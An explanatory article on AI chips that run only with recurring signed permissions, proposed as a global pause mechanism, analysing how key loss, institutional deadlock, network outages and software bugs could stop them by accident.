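# How AI chips that need regular signatures could stop by accident

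## What are signature-gated chips, and how could they stop by accident?

Signature-gated compute consists of AI chips built to run only while they hold a current permission signed by designated bodies. Some people have proposed these chips as a way to make a worldwide pause in AI development possible. The bodies normally sign new permissions on a schedule. To start a pause, they stop signing, and each chip halts when its last permission expires, regardless of where it is or who owns it.

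The chips stop whenever a signature is missing, whatever the reason. A signing body can lose its key, or its members can fail to agree. A network fault can delay a valid signature, and a software error can make the chips reject one. Any of these could stop the chips without anyone intending it. Nobody appears to have built such a regime, so evidence on how likely and how harmful these accidents would be has to come from paper designs and from older systems that also stop when a renewal fails to arrive.

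### Chips, keys and signatures

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic behind AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Papers on this subject usually use Nvidia's H100, a chip with 80 billion transistors, as their example. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Rules can therefore target accelerators without covering phones and laptops.

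A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message. Knowing the public key does not give anyone a practical way to forge a signature. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a lock inside the chip itself, with the public key fixed permanently in the circuits. The chip can then check signatures without holding any secret that its owner might extract. But if the private key is lost, neither the owner nor the manufacturer can make a signature that the chip will accept.

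An *authorization* is a signed message that lets a chip keep running for a limited time or a limited amount of work. An authorization that names a single chip is a *per-chip licence*. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives a sample per-chip licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which is about a week of continuous running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

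### Buterin's pause button

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a worldwide version in *d/acc*, a January 2025 essay on favouring defensive technologies (Buterin, 2025). He prefers to regulate AI through legal liability, and turns to hardware only if liability proves too weak. The goal would then be the ability to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical period, to give humanity more time to prepare.

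Under the scheme, each piece of industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to help discourage extending the scheme to it.

A *signer* is a body whose signature counts towards an authorization. The *threshold* is the number of signers required, written k-of-n when any k of the n signers are enough. Buterin's rule is 3-of-3, so any one body can start a pause deliberately or cause one by failing. A 2-of-3 rule would survive the loss of one signer, but two bodies would have to agree to start a deliberate pause.

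Each authorization would also be a *broadcast signature*, meaning that it is valid for every chip and anyone can copy it. Buterin wants this because the signers would have no practical way to keep one machine running without keeping all the others running too. Laws that order a shutdown lack this property, and he fears that they would come to include exemptions for militaries. As a further safeguard, he suggests that the chips could require a zero-knowledge proof (a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of a claim) that the signers had published their signatures on a blockchain.

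The all-or-nothing property also means that if a broadcast signature never appears, every chip stops, whereas a mistake in one per-chip licence stops only that chip. However, a single good copy of the signature is enough to supply everyone it can be passed on to.

Buterin argues that merely having the capability would do developers little harm until the critical moment came. That is true only if the signatures keep arriving. Three bodies signing weekly for ten years would produce about 1,560 signatures, and under a strict 3-of-3 rule every one is required. The essay does not discuss what would happen if one were missed by accident. Buterin concedes that the scheme has holes and calls it a stopgap, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

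Buterin returned to the idea on 17 December 2025, in a post on X answering US Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for a halt to building large AI data centres. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025), Buterin again proposed preparing the ability to cut 90–99% of computing power at a critical moment, and supported treating very large clusters differently from consumer hardware. Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* also reports that he preferred an emergency control to slowing AI now. Neither account mentions signatures, so the January essay remains the source for that mechanism. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for the moratorium in March 2026, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

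### Why silence means stop

Petrie's 2025 paper uses what he calls a "deadman's switch": the chip halts when signatures stop arriving, much as a train brake engages when the driver lets go of the handle. He explains that a chip designed to run until it received an "off" command would not work, because nobody can reliably deliver a command to chips that may be in unknown places, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. An owner determined to ignore a pause would also only have to block the message.

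His design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each accelerator. Each block controls a minor but essential function, such as routing data left or right, and keeps a counter that starts at zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence raises the counter by a set amount, and each operation lowers it by one. At zero, the block stops performing that function, which makes the chip's results useless. To prevent anyone from reusing an old licence, the block first generates a *nonce*, a random number that the signer must sign to prove the licence is new.

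When a chip's counter reaches zero, the chip is in the same state whether the signers voted for a pause, a fire destroyed their keys, or someone cut a cable. Designers cannot easily fix this by letting chips keep running during faults, because an evader could imitate any fault that was exempted. If chips kept running whenever the network was down, for example, unplugging the network would defeat the pause. Protection against accidents has to come from other measures, mainly spare keys, backup routes for delivering signatures, and extra time on the counter.

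The *cadence* is the time between one scheduled signature and the next, and the *validity period* is how long chips may run on one authorization. The *grace period* is how late a signature can be before chips stop, which equals the validity period minus the cadence. The *pause delay* is the time from a decision to stop signing until the chips halt. If the signers sign every 7 days and each authorization lasts 10 days from signing, the grace period is 3 days. The pause delay then ranges from about 3 days, if they decide to pause just before the next signature is due, to almost 10 days, if they decide just after signing. Buterin specifies a weekly cadence and no grace period.

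### Four families of failure

An *accidental stop* happens when chips halt for want of an authorization although nobody decided to pause. The causes fall into four families.

- **Keys:** a signer loses or destroys its private key, or has to withdraw the key because a thief has copied it.
- **Institutions:** the keys are intact, but a signing body cannot act because of a deadlock, sanctions or its own dissolution.
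- **Delivery:** the signers produce a valid authorization and it fails to reach the chips in time.
- **Bugs:** an error in the signers' software or in the chips makes a signature invalid, or makes the chips reject a valid one.

Some stops are hard to classify as accidental or deliberate. If a government withholds its signature to win an unrelated trade dispute, it acts on purpose, but it has not decided that AI development should pause, so it seems right to count the resulting stop as an accident.

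How bad a stop is depends partly on whether it leaves chips locked or bricked. A *locked* chip runs again as soon as it gets a valid authorization, while a *bricked* chip needs repair or replacement. A late signature leaves chips locked. Losing every copy of a key that the manufacturer has fixed in the circuits would in effect brick them, because nobody could authorize them again.

### What the designers say about accidents

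The idea is older than Buterin's essay. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, and Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed "offline licensing", in which AI chips stop working unless they have an up-to-date licence. In a paper the same year, Petrie turned their outline into a design that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to a chip's firmware, its built-in software. The purpose was to enforce export controls by ensuring that a smuggled chip would soon be worthless.

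One of that design's objectives is to be unobtrusive to approved owners, and Petrie suggests that a chip should ideally store several licences so that its work does not stop unnecessarily. A few pages later he treats stored licences as a threat, because owners who had saved them up could keep computing after the regulator halted approvals. He proposes that regulators could demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. This conflict recurs throughout the subject, because anything that keeps chips running after a missed signature also keeps them running during the first part of a deliberate pause.

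Petrie's 2025 paper covers accidental stops most fully, although it presents most of them as attacks. If someone destroyed all the signing keys, chips would be "permanently disabled", so Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. If someone cut the network, licences valid for some days would allow time to restore contact, by satellite or even by carrying storage devices to the site. He also accepts that flaws in the security blocks could stop legitimate use, and expects the methods chipmakers already apply to other circuits to limit that risk. He explicitly excludes how the authorizing bodies reach their decisions, so the paper does not address institutional failure, and he does not estimate how often any of these failures would occur.

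O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large each licence should be, because smaller licences need more frequent renewals, which have both costs and benefits. They also warn about false alarms from mechanisms such as enclosures that respond to tampering. Even a low rate of false alarms matters in a large cluster. If each chip halted wrongly once in ten years, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose about 27 a day. An operator can plan for these failures because they are scattered. A missing broadcast signature is worse because it affects every chip at once, leaving no working chips in reserve.

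*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing as a "controllable pause button". Licences could renew automatically in normal conditions, and the authorities could refuse renewal when risks rose. On enforcement, the paper stresses the risk that somebody forges a licence. This focus is typical of these papers, which come out of security research and deal chiefly with chips that run when they should not. Several of the usual defences, such as requiring more signers or allowing fewer spare licences, make it more likely that chips stop when they should run.

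### Where things stand in December 2026

Signature-gated compute still appears to be only a proposal, with no law or product that makes AI accelerators depend on recurring signatures from outside bodies. The closest commercial product that O'Gara and colleagues name is Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain processor functions. Two bills in the US Congress sound similar but would do something different.

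The Chip Security Act is about where chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the methods in the draft: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, or signals that a chip sends to show its location. Although this is a lighter duty than requiring regular signatures, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The bill is not yet law. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Faisal also reports that Nvidia will require customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track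 processors for government audits. This kind of tracking shows the authorities where a chip is but does not make the chip need fresh permission to operate.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, covers models and the companies that run them. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The department could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen's *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) describes as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Under the bill, a pause requires an order, so if the department is deadlocked or its message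 is lost, the models keep running. In a signature-gated regime, the same failures would shut the chips down.

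## How does a chip know its permission is current, and what if no new signature reaches it?

A digital signature does not expire by itself, so a copy of last month's authorization still passes the signature check. A chip that checked only the signature could run on one authorization forever, and a pause in issuing new ones would not stop it. The chip therefore also has to check that the authorization is new. It can compare a date in the message with its own clock. It can compare a serial number in the message with the last one it used, and meter how much it has run since. Or it can generate a nonce, a number used only once, and accept only a message in which the signers have signed that nonce.

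Each method stops legitimately used chips in different circumstances. Dates and serial numbers work with a broadcast signature, but only if the chip can keep time, or at least a record, while its power is off. A nonce requires a two-way connection but no such record.

### Dates and clocks

With dated signatures, the signers sign a message such as "valid until 14 March". Each chip stores the signers' public keys and compares the date with its own clock. The message names no chip, so one broadcast signature can serve them all. A chip that has been offline for five weeks needs only the newest signature to restart. Dated signatures seem a natural fit for the weekly scheme that Buterin describes, although he does not specify how a chip would tell one week's signatures from the next.

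The chip needs a clock that its owner cannot set. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a counter that ticks at a steady rate and corrects itself for temperature and pressure. They also discuss batteries inside the chip's enclosure, which would keep protected components running through reboots, shipping and months in storage. Existing processors offer little basis for such a clock. *TriHaRd* (2025), a proposal for helping groups of servers agree on the time, notes that the time source for Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, lies outside that area. *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, finds that existing protected timers have no secure way to synchronise with outside time, so a chip with such a timer can measure how much time has passed but cannot establish the current date.

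If the power fails and the clock's battery is flat, the chip restarts without a date. If it took the date from whatever signature its owner presented, the owner could present the same one after every restart. Storing the latest date in permanent memory would rule out older signatures, but the owner could still replay the last one indefinitely. The chip could instead wait for the correct time from a trusted server, but it would stay locked until it could reach that server, and the regime would depend on one more service.

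Slow clock drift is a minor problem. A cheap quartz crystal that drifts by 20 parts per million is off by about ten minutes after a year. Public time services are also robust. In December 2025 the Boulder campus of NIST, the US standards institute, lost mains power, and its first backup generator failed after running for two days. According to NIST's *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale* (2025), the laboratory went without power for about two hours, but batteries kept the clocks running. The error probably stayed within five millionths of a second, while a chip that only needs to know the day could tolerate an error of about a day. NIST's other two sites were unaffected.

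Software that misreads the date is more dangerous, because it can instantly shift a clock by years. GPS satellites broadcast the date as a count of weeks, and their main civilian signal has room for only 1,024 values. The US government's *GPS Week Number Rollover* explains that the count returns to zero every 19.7 years, most recently on 6 April 2019. That day, New York City's wireless network for its police, fire and other agencies failed, and the city did not fully restore it until 17 April. Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019) concluded that a timely firmware update to the GPS parts at each radio site would have prevented the failure. The US Department of Homeland Security had published a warning a year earlier.

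A similar error would affect signature-gated chips differently depending on what they checked. If the clock jumped back by almost twenty years, a chip that checked only the expiry date would accept every signature ever issued, so withholding new signatures could not stop it. A chip that also checked the start date would reject the current signature as not yet valid, and halt. All such chips with the same faulty software would halt at the same moment, wherever they were. The eleven days New York needed are longer than the ten-day validity period in the earlier example.

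A protective measure could make a clock fault worse. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the sensors that calibrate the clock give abnormal readings, the chip might delete the private keys it uses for licensing or to identify itself. A broken temperature sensor could then permanently disable a chip that would otherwise only have been locked. *Part II*, Petrie and Aarne's (2025) report on adding an auditable monitoring processor to AI accelerators, includes accurate timekeeping and rare false alarms among its 25 design goals, but doesn't put a number on either.

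### Serial numbers and meters

Petrie's 2024 firmware design avoids the need for a date. Each per-chip licence contains the identity of the chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The process runs as follows:

1. When the chip boots, its firmware looks in permanent memory for a licence that names this chip, has a valid signature, states a sensible allowance and has a higher number than any licence the chip has already used.
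2. If it finds none, it reports an error, asks for more licences and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it first records the number as used and then adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

The chip stores the regulator's public key, its own identity, the highest number it has used and the meter reading. The chip has no calendar, so clock errors can't affect it. But a cycle count only roughly measures time. Petrie's sample licence lasts 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, so a chip running continuously would stop more than four hours before a weekly renewal. At 2 billion cycles a second, the licence would last only 5.8 days. The signers would have to set the allowance for the fastest chips, which would leave slower and idle ones with unused cycles when a deliberate pause began.

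The hardware for metering partly exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already counts operations and memory accesses, but also cites an assessment that rates on-chip mechanisms as having "low technological readiness", with no working prototypes. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset today's performance counters, which a licensing scheme could not allow.

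In this design, a power cut ends a licence early, because the chip loses its meter reading but keeps the record that it has used the licence. If the power fails one day into a weekly licence, the chip loses six days of permission and needs another licence to restart. Petrie accepts this loss because preserving the reading would require rewritable memory that nobody outside the chip could alter.

The same rule would work badly with a broadcast signature, which leaves out the chip's identity so that one authorization, say number 412, can serve every chip that week. A chip that had used number 412 and then lost power would have to wait for number 413, even though the signature for 412 was still available to everyone. For a blackout at a random moment in the week, the wait would average three and a half days. The signers could publish a few spare numbers each week, but that would make a pause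 slower.

Alternatively, the meter's reading could survive the power cut. O'Gara and colleagues describe a capacitor that holds enough charge to copy the reading into flash memory as the chip shuts down. They suggest also backing up the reading routinely, perhaps every hour, because flash memory is slow and wears out with constant writing. Without a capacitor, the chip could round up its count of work done each time it restarts. With hourly backups, an honest owner would then lose about an hour of permission instead of several days.

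The record of used numbers can also run out of space. The safest place Petrie finds for it on existing chips is the eFuse memory, a bank of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If each licence blew one, 100 fuses would last less than two years of weekly licences, and every restart would use up another. To make 100 fuses last five years, each licence would have to run for at least 18 days, or about 36 days with 50 fuses. Petrie proposes larger licences as the remedy, but they lengthen the pause delay. A chip with no fuses left could not record another licence, so the licensing regime would permanently disable it even though no part had failed.

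Chips that spend weeks offline cause the opposite problem. A chip that had been off for ten weeks could collect the ten broadcast numbers it had missed and use them one after another. This reserve would help honest owners during an accidental stop, but warehouses of idle chips would be just as useful for evading a pause. A new chip whose record started at zero could run for ten years on 520 old signatures unless the manufacturer set the record forward before sale. O'Gara and colleagues note that a real-time clock would allow each licence to carry a date after which no chip could activate it. This would prevent chips from using expired licences, but they would again need a clock.

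### Nonces and replies

Petrie's 2025 design uses neither the clock nor the permanent record. Each security block generates a random 128-bit nonce. A controller on the chip collects the nonces, and the chip's owner passes them to the authorizer, who signs each one and sends back the resulting licences. The controller distributes the licences, and each block checks the signature against its own nonce before raising its allowance. Each block stores only a public key fixed in its circuits, the nonce it is waiting to have signed and its remaining allowance.

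A date error cannot stop these blocks, and they have no fuses to exhaust. A chip restarts the same way after a year offline as after a minute, with no missed licences to collect. But each block accepts only a reply to its own nonce, so a single signature cannot be broadcast to all of them. The design also lacks the all-or-nothing property that Buterin wanted, because signers who receive separate requests can answer one owner and ignore another.

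A long-lasting licence gives chips a grace period when the network fails, but only while the power stays on, because each block's allowance starts at zero at power-on. If each licence is good for ten days and a data centre loses power for one minute on the second day, the other eight days are lost. No chip on the site can compute until it has sent its nonces to the signers and received their replies. An ordinary reboot for maintenance has the same effect.

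Petrie also sketches a block without a random number generator. The block builds each nonce from its own identity and a count of the licences it has used, and it blows one antifuse, another kind of write-once memory, per licence. He calculates that 2,000 antifuses would be enough for daily licences over five years. The daily licences would use 1,825 of them, leaving 175 for restarts, or 35 a year. These nonces are predictable, so signers who knew a block's count could sign its next licence without first receiving a message from it. Licences could then be sent one way, from signer to block, as in the 2024 design, but owners could again stockpile them.

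A check of this sort can reject honest chips. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), from Texas A&M University, proposes enforcing export controls by confirming that a chip is still in an approved region. A regulator's server sends the chip a nonce over a private 5G mobile network and times the reply. If the reply arrives in time, the server issues a short signed "execution lease", and the chip halts when its lease runs out. In a simulation, the researchers set the time limit so that 99.9% of honest replies would pass, so one honest round in 1,000 fails.

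PowerCATS, an earlier system they build on, erases a chip's key after a failed check, so the chip can't start again. With hourly checks and a failure rate of one in 1,000, fewer than two honest chips in 10,000 would still work after a year. The leases fix this by locking a chip that fails only until it next passes a check. Even so, about 100 honest chips in a cluster of 100,000 would fail in every round. If each lease covered two rounds, a chip would stop only after two failures in a row, which would happen about once in a million tries if failures were independent. But failures would often be linked. Rajaraman and colleagues expect one 5G cell to serve hundreds or thousands of chips, and they design the chips to halt when the radio link fails, so one broken cell would stop all the chips it serves at once.

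### Two billion licences a day

Per-block licences also create an enormous amount of work for the signers. To estimate the chance that two nonces will ever match, Petrie assumes 1,000 security blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day. Multiplying these gives 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second. A weekly broadcast scheme would need one signature from each signer in the same week in which the nonce scheme needed 14 billion. (Petrie puts the five-year total at about 36 trillion licences. His own figures multiply to 3.65 trillion, but a repeated nonce is wildly improbable in either case.)

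Under a 3-of-3 rule, each of the three bodies would have to sign 23,000 times a second, and ten million chips would raise the rate to 230,000. A modest group of servers could compute that many signatures, but keeping the service running is harder. Each body would have to keep its private key in constant use on computers that the outside world can reach, whereas a body that signs once a week can keep its key offline in a vault and has days to fix a broken machine. Signers could reduce the load by combining many nonces into one short digest and signing that, but they would still have to receive every nonce and return a separate proof to every block.

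### How long do connections fail?

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, publishes quarterly reviews of major internet disruptions. The durations in the table come from *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (Cloudflare, 2026), which covers January to March 2026, and *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026), which covers April to June.

| Place and start | Cause | Duration |
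|---|---|---|
| Iran, 28 February | Government shutdown during military strikes | 88 days |
| Iran, 8 January | Government shutdown | About 19 days, with two brief partial returns |
| Uganda, 13 January | Government shutdown before an election | About 4 days near zero; full service after 13 days |
| Republic of Congo, 1 January | Damage to a submarine cable | About 63 hours |
| Republic of Congo, 15 March | Shutdown during an election | About 60 hours |
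| Cuba, three times in March | Collapse of the electricity grid | About 17, 30 and 27 hours |
| Saint Lucia, 21 June | Cut fibre cable | About 20 hours at one large provider |
| Tanzania, 27 June | Power cut | At least 5 hours |
| Sudan, ten times in April | Government shutdown during exams | About 3.5 hours each |

Interruptions caused by cut cables and power failures lasted between a few hours and three days. Governments ordered the long interruptions, and official assurances about them were unreliable. On 5 January, eight days before Uganda's shutdown, the authorities there were still calling predictions of a shutdown "false, misleading". Chips with the three-day grace period from the earlier example would have kept running through both Congolese interruptions, with only nine hours to spare in the longer one, but not through the shutdown in Uganda or either of those in Iran.

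These figures overstate the danger to a well-connected data centre. They measure traffic from a whole country or a large provider, and an industrial site may have its own cables and satellite links. Even during Iran's second shutdown, well under 1% of the earlier traffic still left the country. Cloudflare cites reports that the government allowed selected users to reach approved sites, and a government that cuts off its citizens would presumably want its own AI chips to keep running. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) suggests that small messages also got through, although the transaction data cannot show who could connect. The reviews cover only notable, confirmed cases, so nobody can derive a failure rate for data centres from them.

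In another respect, the durations look too reassuring, because electricity and communications tend to fail together. Each of Cuba's three grid collapses cut the country's internet traffic by between about half and three quarters. Storm Kristin left more than 850,000 customers in Portugal without electricity on 28 January and cut internet traffic by up to 70% in the worst-hit region. Under Petrie's 2025 design, a site that lost power in such an event would restart with no allowance when its connection was least reliable. Large data centres have backup generators, but NIST's generators did not prevent its outage.

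The signers' end of the connection can fail too. In March 2026 drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Ohlsen reports that on 30 April, two months later, Amazon still described its cloud region there as unable to support customers reliably. A signer that answered nonces from a single site could be unable to sign for that long. If it instead broadcast a weekly signature, it could do so from any working computer, provided it still had its key.

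Attackers can also overload a service with junk requests, in a denial-of-service attack. Cloudflare (2026) blocked more than 8,200 of these an hour between July and September 2026, and found that attacks were becoming shorter and more frequent. A broadcast signature is a poor target because, once one copy has left the signers, attackers would have to block every further copy until the grace period ran out. A nonce service is an easier target because it has to receive requests from every site, and under a 3-of-3 rule attackers need to disable only one of the three signers. A short attack would do little harm to chips with days of allowance left, but it would delay every chip that had just restarted. O'Gara and colleagues propose using large numbers of servers to defend location checks, but a signer that did the same would have to put its private key, or pieces of it, in more places.

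### Satellites, couriers and sites with no connection

Petrie's remedies for a broken network (longer licences, satellite links and hand-carried storage) all work much better for a broadcast signature than for nonces.

A broadcast authorization from three signers would need about 200 bytes with a common type of signature. A satellite could transmit it to any site with a receiving antenna, a courier could bring it on paper, or somebody could read it over the telephone. The site would not have to reply, and the same message would work for one chip or 100,000.

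With nonces, someone first has to get data out of the site. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes. If that figure is per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would send out roughly one gigabyte per round. The licences coming back, signed by three bodies, would total about 20 gigabytes. A satellite link of 100 megabits a second could carry them in half an hour, and they would fit on an ordinary memory stick. But the link has to transmit as well as receive, and a government that has ordered a shutdown may not permit a transmitter.

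The main problem with couriers is delay. Suppose the round trip to the signers takes two days, each licence lasts half a day, and a block can wait on only one nonce at a time. The chips could then run at most a quarter of the time. Ten-day licences would avoid these gaps until the next power cut, after which the chips would sit idle for two days while the courier travelled. If the blocks store pending nonces in memory that needs power, a second cut during the journey would make the returning licences unusable.

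Some sites never have an outside connection because their operators keep sensitive computers "air-gapped", meaning physically separate from other networks, so that nobody can steal data over the internet. Serial numbers suit these sites well. In Petrie's 2024 design, the owner sends the regulator a list of chip identities, by email if necessary, and then carries the licences in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and Al Ramiah and colleagues also envisage licences on physical media. The regulator must still decide how many licences to hand over at once. A year's supply would make an accidental stop very unlikely, but it would also let the operator ignore a pause for a year.

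Nonces are harder to use with an air gap because they have to leave the site. Petrie acknowledges that the outgoing data may raise fears of leaks. Those fears would be reasonable, because a list of random numbers looks exactly like an encrypted file. In every round, a security officer at a military laboratory would have to let a gigabyte of unreadable data leave the building, with no way to confirm that it contained only nonces. A dated broadcast signature avoids this problem because data only has to go in, but it requires a clock that keeps the right date for years with no outside source to correct it. Ordinary drift over that time would be too small to matter, but the clock would lose the date if its battery went flat.

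### Proof of publication on a blockchain

Buterin suggests an optional proof that the signers published their signatures on a blockchain. This would stop them from announcing a pause and then secretly supplying signatures to a favoured owner. It would also help with delivery, because thousands of computers around the world keep copies of a major blockchain. But even if three signatures were ready on time, the blockchain would still have to accept them, somebody would have to compute the proof, and the chip would have to verify it.

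Large blockchains sometimes malfunction. On Ethereum, the participating computers vote to make each batch of transactions final, after which it is practically impossible to reverse. In May 2023 this process stopped twice, for about 25 minutes on the 11th and about an hour on the 12th, because some of the voting software could not handle its workload. New transactions still went through, but a chip that accepted only final ones would have had to wait. An hour's delay would matter little to a chip that needs a signature every week, and a grace period of a few days would cover even a much longer failure.

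Changes to the blockchain's rules are a more serious risk. Ethereum has upgraded its rules roughly once a year since 2022, and an AI chip may stay in use for five years or more. If the manufacturer built the method of checking proofs into the chip's circuits, an upgrade could leave the chip unable to recognise any later proof, and the chip would stop even though all three bodies had signed on time. If the manufacturer made the method updatable, every chip, including those at air-gapped sites, would need the update before the upgrade took effect.

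## What happens if a signing key is lost or stolen?

A private key is a short piece of data, typically 32 bytes, and a signer can lose it as easily as any other file. A disk fails, somebody wipes the wrong device, or the only employee who knows the password dies. The signer may not find out until the next signing date, when it tries to sign and can't. If the other signers can't meet the threshold without it, every chip halts when its current authorization runs out.

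Theft is harder to notice than loss, because the thief copies the key and the signer can keep using the original. The copy is of little use while genuine authorizations are available to everybody, but during a pause, a thief with enough keys can forge authorizations that the chips accept. Under a broadcast scheme, a single forgery posted online would restart every chip whose owner chose to use it. Under a nonce scheme, the thief would have to run a signing service during the pause, which is easier for the authorities to find.

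Under a 3-of-3 rule, a single stolen key can be enough to defeat a pause. The rule is meant to let any one body start a pause alone by refusing to sign. But if the other two bodies disagree and keep signing, anyone with a copy of the first body's key can add the missing signature, and the chips will keep running.

A body that discovers its signing key has been stolen can retire the key, but then it can no longer sign, and the chips stop just as if it had lost the key. If it keeps using the key instead, the chips keep running, but it can no longer pause them. To avoid both outcomes, it has to install a new public key in the chips, which only some designs allow.

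### Where the chip keeps the public key

In Petrie's 2025 design, the factory wires the public key into each security block as mask ROM, a memory whose contents are part of the circuit. He prefers this to writing the key into antifuses after manufacture, when someone could write the wrong key by accident or on purpose. But nobody can change a mask ROM later, so if the matching private key is lost, the owner's only remedy is to buy new chips. If someone steals the private key, the chips will accept the thief's signatures for as long as the chips work.

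The firmware design that Petrie published in 2024 makes it easier to recover from a lost key. It puts the regulator's public key in the firmware, which the chip maker signs, and the chip boots only from firmware with the chip maker's signature. If the regulator lost its signing key, the chip maker could issue firmware with a new public key, and each chip would run again once its owner had installed it.

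An update is less reliable against theft, because the owner decides whether to install it. Petrie's design includes a ratchet, a counter that only goes up and prevents a chip from returning to older firmware. But if the owner never updates, the ratchet has no effect and the chip will go on accepting the stolen key. In normal times, the signers can force most owners to update by signing new authorizations only with the new key. They can't do this if they discover the theft during a pause, because they have no authorizations to offer. Switching keys also stops any honest owner's chip that has missed the update.

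The chip maker also has authority over the chips because it signs their firmware. It could install its own public key or remove the licence check, and so end a pause that all three signers supported. Petrie argues that chip makers should probably not decide on licences, because they have a conflict of interest, but his design gives them a key they could use to overrule those who do. He also warns that someone could steal the firmware key, or persuade an employee of the chip maker to add a back door. Losing the firmware key would be less serious than losing a signer's key. The chips would keep running because they don't need new firmware every week, but nobody could repair them.

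Alternatively, the signers could approve new keys themselves. The chip would store the public keys in rewritable memory and replace one when enough of the current signers had signed the replacement. Under 3-of-3, this would not help after a loss, because the approval would need a signature from the missing key. Under 2-of-3, the two remaining signers could install a new key for the third. They could also install one they secretly controlled, and the third body could then no longer take part in signing.

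### Backups, hardware modules and batch keys

Petrie's encrypted backups greatly reduce the risk of loss. If each of two sites has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, and the fires are independent, the chance of losing both copies in the same year is one in 10,000. But a second copy also gives a thief another place to steal the key from. Encryption makes a stolen backup useless without the key that decrypts it, but the signer must then keep that key too, and losing it makes all the backups unusable.

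He also recommends hardware security modules (HSMs), which are tamper-resistant devices that store a private key and make signatures internally, so the key never leaves in readable form. An HSM makes the key much harder to copy, but an intruder who takes over the computer connected to it may still be able to make it sign a forged authorization. High-grade modules erase their keys when their sensors detect tampering. This protects against theft but adds another way to lose the key, so backups are even more important for a signer that uses an HSM.

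Petrie's third measure is to use different keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage from one theft or loss. With 20 equal batches, a thief who obtained the keys for one batch could keep 5% of the chips running during a pause. Losing one batch's keys would also disable only 5%. But this would help little if the signers kept all 20 sets of keys in the same vault, because one fire or burglary could take them all. Batch keys also weaken the all-or-nothing property that Buterin wanted. The signers would publish 20 signatures every week instead of one, and could withhold the signature for a batch that had gone mainly to one country, shutting down chips there while the other batches kept running.

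Some of Petrie's other security measures increase the number of keys that a signer has to look after. A future quantum computer might be able to calculate a private key from the public key, which would let an attacker steal the key without breaking in. He therefore suggests building several types of security block into each chip, each using a different cryptographic method. But the chip can't compute correctly without all its blocks, so if each method has its own private key, losing any one of those keys stops the chip.

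One type of block uses a secret that it shares with the authorizer. If each of a million chips had 1,000 such blocks, and each secret took 32 bytes, the authorizer would have to protect a 32-gigabyte database. It would need the database for every renewal and could never replace the secrets, because the blocks store their copies in write-once memory.

### The cryptographers who lost their own election

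In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptography, could not decrypt the results of its own election. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the announcement. The association had used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. Three members of the election committee acted as trustees, and each held part of the key material needed to decrypt the tally. The system required all three parts so that no two trustees could conspire to read individual votes or determine the outcome. One trustee had "irretrievably lost" a private key, which the association called an honest mistake, and this made it technically impossible to recover the result.

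The trustee was Moti Yung, a researcher at Google. According to heise online's *WTF*, voting to fill seven positions had gone on for a month. The association started a new election at once, and Yung resigned as a trustee. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the new election used a 2-of-3 rule. Heise online adds that trustees had to follow a written procedure for handling their keys.

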